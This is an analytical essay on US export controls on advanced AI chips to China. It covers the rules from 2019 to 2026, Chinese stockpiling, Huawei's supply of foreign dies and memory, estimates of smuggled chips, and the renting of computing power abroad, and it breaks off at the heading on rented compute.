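On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not freely supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) also covered 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States. It required a licence for every item subject to American export rules, with a "presumption of denial", so officials would normally refuse. The main reason it gave was an indictment accusing Huawei of evading American sanctions on Iran. Four days later the Department of Commerce (2019) announced a temporary licence for some transactions. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment, and Huawei lost its supply from TSMC.

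The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

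For AI chips, the limit was roughly the performance of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips with modern transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. The nanometre figures for logic chips are names for generations of manufacturing process, and a lower number means a newer generation. Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and consider applications for foreign-owned factories case by case.

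SMIC had already passed the limit for logic chips. In 2022 it made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, which experts had not thought possible, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The equipment rule therefore came too late to stop SMIC from developing that process, but it could still make it harder to expand production or develop a more advanced one.

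The equipment controls took effect the same day, and the chip controls two weeks later. When companies complained about the haste, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The 2022 limit applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed and sold versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with simpler limits based on a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area. It also required licences for exports to many more countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In May 2026 the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding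 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' operations abroad.

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

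The equipment controls depend on allies. The United States accounts for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, according to figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted sales, but their controls have historically been looser than the American ones.

### Selling weaker chips

After the 2023 revision Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing power than the H100 but fast memory. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the department said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

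The Chinese government then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, since its companies were so short of compute. But a government that wants its own chip industry also has a reason to give up some compute now, because Huawei may lose a sale each time a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip. Whatever its motive, the Chinese government has caused part of the country's shortage of Nvidia chips since 2025, so a forecaster can't attribute all of it to American controls.

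On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of about that level. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely. An exporter may send China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships for use in the United States.

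### The rule of 16 November 2026

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but took another eighteen months to replace it. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

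The replacement deals with remote access directly. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions, which came into force on 19 November.

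An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is under 1 percent of the 100,000 chips that xAI, an American AI company, had in its Memphis cluster when CSIS was writing. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked data centres, because the rule adds them together.

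Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classes as having a higher risk of diversion. It exempts American companies' data centres in those five countries from this requirement, and systems used by online retailers and social media companies from the limit on remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users. It is too early to measure how much compute the rule will deny Chinese companies.

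### Aims without dates

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) treats the speech as a preview of the rules.

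Sullivan's phrase describes an aim, though it is sometimes read as a forecast that China would fall far behind. He did not say how large a lead was possible, so neither a three-month lead nor a ten-year lead would prove him right or wrong. In its December 2024 announcement, the Bureau likewise gave two objectives, slowing China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry, but no number of years for either.

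The official aim has also changed. The stated purpose of the conditions in the January 2026 rule is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That aim would be met even if China were just behind the United States, but Sullivan's would not.

These documents are more cautious than American officials were about the Soviet bomb. Groves told Congress how many years the Soviet Union would need to build one, so historians can measure how far off he was.

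### Predictions that can be checked

People outside the rulemaking made more definite predictions. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China could not buy advanced lithography machines it would eventually develop them itself. In December 2024 his successor, Christophe Fouquet, told a Dutch newspaper that without ASML's most advanced machines China would lag 10 to 15 years behind the West. Both could be right, since Wennink gave no date.

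Others forecast the controls' effect on AI itself. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. By November he said he had thought the chip restrictions would hold China back, and was surprised at how quickly Chinese models had caught up. A year later Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that China was going to win the AI race. Huang wanted permission to sell chips in China, and soon softened the remark.

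In October 2023, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security said in WTTL's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* that the United States could slow China's advances but not stop them.

McGuire's forecasts are the easiest to check because they include numbers and dates. McGuire compares Nvidia and Huawei by multiplying the performance of the chips each plans to release by assumed production. Even if Huawei makes four million chips in 2027, ten times the highest public estimate for 2025, McGuire expects it to produce only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

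| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | What it measures | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Wennink | China will eventually make its own advanced lithography machines | Chip process | Open, with no deadline |
| October 2023 | Chilukuri | Controls can slow China but not stop it | Technology in general | Right that they would not stop it; the slowing is hard to measure |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | The United States is two or three years ahead | Model quality | Too long; the gap is now months |
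| December 2024 | Fouquet | China will lag 10 to 15 years | Chip process | Open |
| Before the end of 2025 | CSIS | 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025 | Total compute | Probably too high for China |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department | China will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Chip output | At the low end of other estimates |
| November 2025 | Huang | China will win the AI race | Presumably model quality | Not so far, with no deadline |
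| December 2025 | McGuire | Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from 5 times | Chip performance | Due in 2027 |
| December 2025 | McGuire | Huawei will produce at most 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 | Total compute | Due in 2027 and 2028, when full-year figures exist |

The CSIS total for China is probably too high because it includes 1.9 million Huawei chips over 2024 and 2025. The public estimates that McGuire collects for 2025 range from 200,000 to 400,000 chips, so Huawei would have needed to make at least 1.5 million in 2024 to reach that figure. The CSIS total also includes large assumed sales of the H20, but the United States halted those sales for three months and China then discouraged them.

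So far, forecasts that China would struggle to make advanced chips have been more accurate than forecasts that it would fall years behind in AI. In December 2025 McGuire judged that SMIC still could not produce chips more advanced than 7 nanometres, the process Nvidia had last used for the A100. But while SMIC was stuck there, the lead over China in AI that Schmidt had put at two or three years shrank to months.

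McGuire also measures the value of H200 sales in years. He estimates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could produce for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The arithmetic is plausible. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT about half as fast, so even four million 950DTs in 2027 would equal only about two million H200s. But the estimate covers only how long Chinese factories would need to match the shipment. It leaves out the chips China already has and those it rents or smuggles, and it doesn't estimate how much later Chinese models would appear without the H200s.

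### Why the effect might come late

Supporters of the controls plausibly argue that the gap between American and Chinese models is short because the chip shortage has not had time to take full effect. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. CSIS reasons from the same trend that China can cope for now by combining smuggled chips, weaker American chips and its own, and concentrating them in a few places. It thought China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American ones at the time, and might keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. But if the trend continues, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and CSIS expects this improvised supply to fail.

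A short calculation shows how long that could take. Let k be the rival's usable compute divided by what the largest training run needs today. If the requirement grows g-fold each year and the rival's compute grows h-fold, the rival can still match the largest run for

T = ln k / ln(g/h) years.

Suppose the rival starts with ten times the compute it needs, and that need grows by a factor of g = 4.2 each year. If it gets no more chips, it falls short after about 19 months. If its compute doubles every year, it has about three years, and if it triples, almost seven. Until then, a control that will eventually work looks like a failure. The uranium needed for a first bomb stayed roughly fixed, so every tonne the Soviet Union mined brought the end of the shortage closer, but a rival short of chips can add to its stock every year and still fall further behind what it needs.

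The shortage already appears to be affecting Chinese companies. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for a model it released in December 2025. These statements are useful evidence because they come from a company the controls are meant to hold back, though American AI companies also want more chips than Nvidia can supply.

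The argument's weak point is its assumption that a rival must match the leader's largest training run. If Chinese developers can get the same result with less compute, their requirement grows more slowly than 4.2-fold, and T gets longer. CSIS itself expects China to look for such methods and warns that it may find a route American planners have not considered. The American Action Forum draws a similar lesson from the Cold War's CoCom controls, which it says delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

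An argument that the effect will come later is also hard to refute unless it has a deadline. McGuire's forecasts give an early deadline of late 2027. If Nvidia's best chip is 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by then and Chinese models are still only months behind, the chip gap will have been a poor guide to the model gap. That result would not contradict the CSIS forecast, in which China runs short of chips only when a single model needs millions of them, which may not happen until 2030.

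## Stockpiles built before and between the bans

The chip shortage has come late partly because Chinese companies bought heavily before each rule took effect. Suppose a company normally buys 100,000 chips a year and learns that a ban may start in six months. If it buys at three times its usual rate until then, it gets 150,000 chips instead of 50,000. The extra 100,000 chips equal a year of normal purchases, so the ban doesn't leave the company worse off until a year after it starts.

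A company that buys chips early pays sooner and its chips age sooner, but even a small chance of a ban can justify doing so. If buying early costs 20 percent of a chip's price, and doing without the chip would cost the company twice that price, buying early is worthwhile when the chance of a ban exceeds 10 percent.

### Nvidia chips designed to fit each rule

Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, a month after the first controls. By August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics. About $1 billion was for delivery in 2023, including some 100,000 A800s, and the other $4 billion was for 2024. The companies feared that the United States would soon ban these chips too.

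The United States announced the second ban in October 2023. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the ban was due to start on 17 November. But on 24 October the company disclosed that the ban applied immediately (Fortune, 2023), which left more than $5 billion of 2024 orders in doubt.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year or so that these chips were legal. Together they have the computing power of about 155,000 H100s. The H800s account for three-quarters of this, since each one calculates as fast as an H100, and an A800 only about a third as fast.

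Chinese companies also rushed to order the H20, which Nvidia launched in the first half of 2024. By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about a million of them, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May if possible. KrASIA quotes an executive at a Chinese technology company as saying that the whole industry expected a ban. Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

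However, orders are a poor measure of a stockpile. Nvidia had shipped only several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders when the United States began requiring licences in April. The company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 inventory and lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter, according to Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk estimates that China had by then received a total of about 1.5 million H20s. These equal only about 224,000 H100e, though this figure does not account for their fast memory.

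### Huawei's foreign dies and memory

Huawei also built up large stocks of parts for its own chips. The processor dies came from TSMC, despite the restrictions of 2020. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and one of these matched a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips of this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

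Unlike this stock, which came from evading an existing ban, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was bought before a new one. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected American controls. The Manila Times' *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung HBM chips* (2024) reported that they had been buying more since the start of the year and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. In late November Fortune (2024) reported that the coming rules would cover HBM. The rules came out on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully.

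Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in that one month, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI chips, so it probably had plenty of HBM to sell at short notice. Nvidia could not fill its rush orders for the H20 in time.

These stocks probably explain much of the disagreement about how many chips Huawei made in 2025. The American government's figure of at most 200,000 was for chips made in China. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000, including those with TSMC dies, and Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000. Counting only what Chinese factories produce leaves out the stock, just as counting only what Soviet mines produced in 1945 would have left out the uranium seized in Germany.

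### How long the stocks last

The time a stock lasts is

T = S / (U − D),

where S is the stock, U is the amount the rival uses each year, and D is the amount it can get each year from other sources. If D reaches U before the stock runs out, the rival never experiences the shortage.

A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs in 2025, which would use 1.46 million dies. At that rate, 2.9 million dies would last about two years, or 19 months if a fifth of the chips fail in assembly. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about June 2026. Engineers had found TSMC dies in the 910C by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

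Epoch AI gives enough detail to track the decline of the HBM stockpile. It assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks reached Huawei, and that a fifth of the chips fail in assembly and waste their memory. A 910B contains four stacks and a 910C contains eight, so including waste, each working 910B uses up five stacks and each working 910C ten.

| Huawei's stock of foreign HBM | Millions of stacks |
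|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the 13 million | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, late 2024 and 2025 | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. They would last between four and five months if Huawei kept using 7.6 million stacks a year. (The true rate was slightly lower, because the 7.6 million includes some production in late 2024.) Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. If Huawei could get all of them and use them in the same chips, its stock would last half a year (2.8 / [7.6 − 2]). HBM smuggled in 2025 may have left Huawei with another 1.5 million stacks for 2026, by an estimate that Epoch AI calls highly speculative. That would extend the half-year to about nine months. In every case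 the stock runs out during 2026, as Epoch AI also assumes.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, its initial stockpile would have been 25 percent larger, but its stockpile at the start of 2026 would have been almost twice as large, at 5.4 million.

By the same figures, Samsung sent 7 million stacks in December 2024, during the month's notice before the ban took effect. If 80 percent of them went to Huawei, that share covered almost nine months of production at the 2025 rate. An immediate ban would have stopped those shipments, but not the purchases that Chinese companies had made earlier in the year because they expected a ban.

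### Chips that age and machines that keep producing

Dividing a stock by yearly use makes sense for dies and memory because assembling chips uses them up, but a finished chip can work in a data centre for years. Some chips burn out, which ChinaTalk's totals don't account for, but the larger loss comes from the rest falling behind what developers need. If the largest training run keeps needing 4.2 times as much computing power each year, the trend McGuire describes, a stock of chips just large enough for that run today will provide less than 6 percent of the computing power needed for the largest run in two years. Companies can still use the old chips to serve customers and run smaller experiments.

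Chipmaking equipment lasts longer than stockpiled chips and keeps producing new ones. China spent $38 billion on products and services from the five leading toolmakers in their 2024 financial years, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. This was 66 percent more than in 2022. Three of the five companies are American, one is Dutch (ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron).

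Differences between the allies' controls gave Chinese companies time to buy. According to Patel and colleagues, the United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules, and the Netherlands and Japan often adopt their own about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, a Chinese factory can order years' worth of machines. From 2022 to 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on American restricted lists fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion.

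Chinese buyers also switched to machines they could still legally buy. Immersion machines were the most capable type still available to China, and in late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best models. Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Dutch rules let most Chinese factories buy it, although it can make 7-nanometre chips. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

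China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, so not all of this was stockpiling. But China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, as one would expect if Chinese customers had bought ahead.

SMIC appears to have enough ASML machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). A wafer is the silicon disc from which a foundry cuts its dies. The article cites an analyst's assumption of 30 good AI dies per wafer. At that yield, SMIC could use a tenth of this capacity to make about 2.5 million AI dies a year, nearly as many as Huawei got from TSMC in total.

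The machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, and the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that factories can't stay competitive without the toolmakers' help. But losing that help may not stop production. The memory company YMTC lost American equipment and servicing in 2022, yet had record results in 2026.

### The shortage in 2026

Supporters of the controls reply that a stockpile postpones a shortage without ending it. For logic dies, the delay seems to have been long enough, because Huawei could use foreign dies while SMIC learned to make more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, before the TSMC dies ran out.

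The HBM stock did not last until Chinese companies were making their own in volume. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that none was yet doing so. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM, and a broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. The price is weaker evidence than the request to customers, because it comes from one unnamed dealer and memory is so scarce worldwide that even Nvidia is reducing the amount in a coming chip.

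Huawei's remaining stock of high-bandwidth memory is also becoming less useful. Most of it is HBM2E, an older type that fits the 910C chip but not the newer 950DT, so Huawei can use it up only by continuing to make the 910C.

*Innovation under Pressure* concludes that the American chokepoint strategy has failed. That conclusion fits chipmaking equipment better than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although the two are connected. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, and it can use them to make HBM. If it succeeds, those tools will have helped to replace the stockpiled HBM, but a year or more after Huawei needed the replacement.

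The shortage has still not reduced the number of chips Huawei makes. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, half of them with slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

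## Smuggled chips and rented computing

Chinese companies kept getting access to advanced Nvidia chips after the bans took effect. Smugglers brought some into China, and Chinese companies rented others in data centres abroad. In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China had the computing power of about 1.4 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases and its own production, 452,000 from smuggling and just over a million from renting. By those figures, a forecaster who counted only legal imports and Chinese production would have missed slightly more than half of the compute Chinese companies could use.

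### Estimating what nobody records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that compute equivalent to about 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's, excluding chips rented abroad. At the top of the range, most of the AI compute inside China would be smuggled.

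Epoch AI based this figure on two kinds of evidence. Court documents and press investigations describe diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain outside China. Other reporting describes resale inside China, where dealers sell these chips legally and advertise them openly. Every smuggled chip must both leave the legal supply chain and reach a user, so estimates based on diversion and resale should be similar.

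The diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e. A simplified version of the step from these allegations to a total is

N = A × p / d,

where A is the alleged amount, p is the share of it that really reached China, and d is the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected.

Nobody has measured the detection rate, d, for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a regular smuggler once can expose years of earlier shipments.

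The value of p is also uncertain, because Epoch AI thinks that as little as half of the largest alleged diversion, and possibly none of the second largest, may have reached China. A rough allowance is to count three-quarters of the largest, half of the second largest and all of the rest, then subtract a further fifth for inaccurate reporting. That leaves about 153,000 H100e.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the allowances (H100e) |
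|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80 percent | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to the result of Epoch AI's much more detailed simulation of the diversion cases, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about d, which alone changes the total eightfold.

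Using one detection rate for every case may also be a mistake, because smuggling tens of thousands of chips is probably easier to notice than smuggling dozens. If investigators detect 80 percent of smuggling on the largest scale but only 10 percent of the rest, the two largest cases imply that about 160,000 H100e were smuggled on that scale, and the smaller cases imply about 240,000 more. The sum of 400,000 is well below Epoch AI's central estimate, and most of it would come from small smugglers.

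To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, a method it took from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Typical values, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then allowed for chips smuggled by buyers who make their own arrangements, which it estimated at about 18 percent of the total.

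The evidence on dealers is limited. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that year to 20 to 200 dealers. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

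Epoch AI gave the diversion cases more weight when it combined the two results. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them pulls the median up. Some of the same chips probably appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. For example, the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, and some of those may be in the servers from the largest diversion case.

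### Comparison with earlier estimates

| Estimate (H100e, medians) | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Total | 90 percent range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not estimated | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

(Medians of separate years don't add up exactly to the median of the total.)

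CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e, but Epoch AI converted the estimate to 103,000 H100e because some of the chips would have been older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is about 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but more than 50 percent higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

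The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate. They also depend on which cases become public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it to 312,000.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a sales manager and a contractor, according to Agent Phenomenology's *Observatory*. The prosecutors allege that the three conspired to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

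The indictment alleges that a front company ordered the servers and sent most of them on to China. But the only specific amount it alleges went to China is $510 million of servers, in April and May 2025. At the same price per unit of computing power, that would be about 29,000 H100e. The court has not yet tested either figure.

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that provides compute to Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 50,000 unaccounted-for chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The gap does not prove that the chips went to China.

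The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, ABC News reports. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

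The other cases are much smaller. Allegations about the company Aperia involve about 10,000 H100s, and nine further cases together involve about 20,000 H100e. One of the nine, against Hao Global, led to a plea deal that puts the amount believed to have reached China at 1,776 H100e. The plea deal is firmer evidence than an allegation, but it covers less than 1 percent of the total. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study based on Chinese government records and trade data, identifies university purchases as another way restricted chips probably reach Chinese users.

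Customs officers intercept very little by comparison. In June 2026 Malaysian officers seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). They also stopped a shipment worth 12.2 million US dollars in October (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together the two seizures equal roughly 1 percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case.

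### What trade statistics add

Customs records can show signs of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

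If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers like those in the Supermicro case, the servers would hold about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. Some of these chips may also appear in the diversion cases, so the figure is mainly a check on the estimate and shouldn't be added to the total.

Trade records also differ for reasons other than smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The same customs category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China.

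Price helps to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. They put the value of suspected AI servers visible in public trade statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the Supermicro price, that would be about 620,000 H100e in one year, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled computing up to the end of 2025. This conversion is rough, but it suggests the prosecutions had not stopped the trade.

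### Why renting chips abroad was lawful

American export rules apply to goods that cross borders. If a data centre in Malaysia legally bought Nvidia chips and kept them there, a Chinese company could rent them over the internet without importing anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued several opinions since 2009 that cloud services were not an item it could control, according to IAPS's explainer *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the act, which would give the bureau this power, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

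The Bureau could have acted without a new law by attaching conditions to the chips' export licences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment thinks officials probably held back because they did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

Some rental arrangements were illegal. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article on the risks of using Southeast Asian compute, mentions companies on the Entity List renting without a licence, and renting through shell companies that hide the real customer. Most renting was legal, and people in the industry described training models abroad and running them in China as a common compromise.

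The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This casts doubt on ChinaTalk's suggestion that the distance to foreign data centres makes their chips unsuitable for large training runs. The fast links that training needs are inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second between the data centre and an engineer in Beijing hardly matters.

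In July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security was investigating how Chinese companies rented chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How much compute China rented

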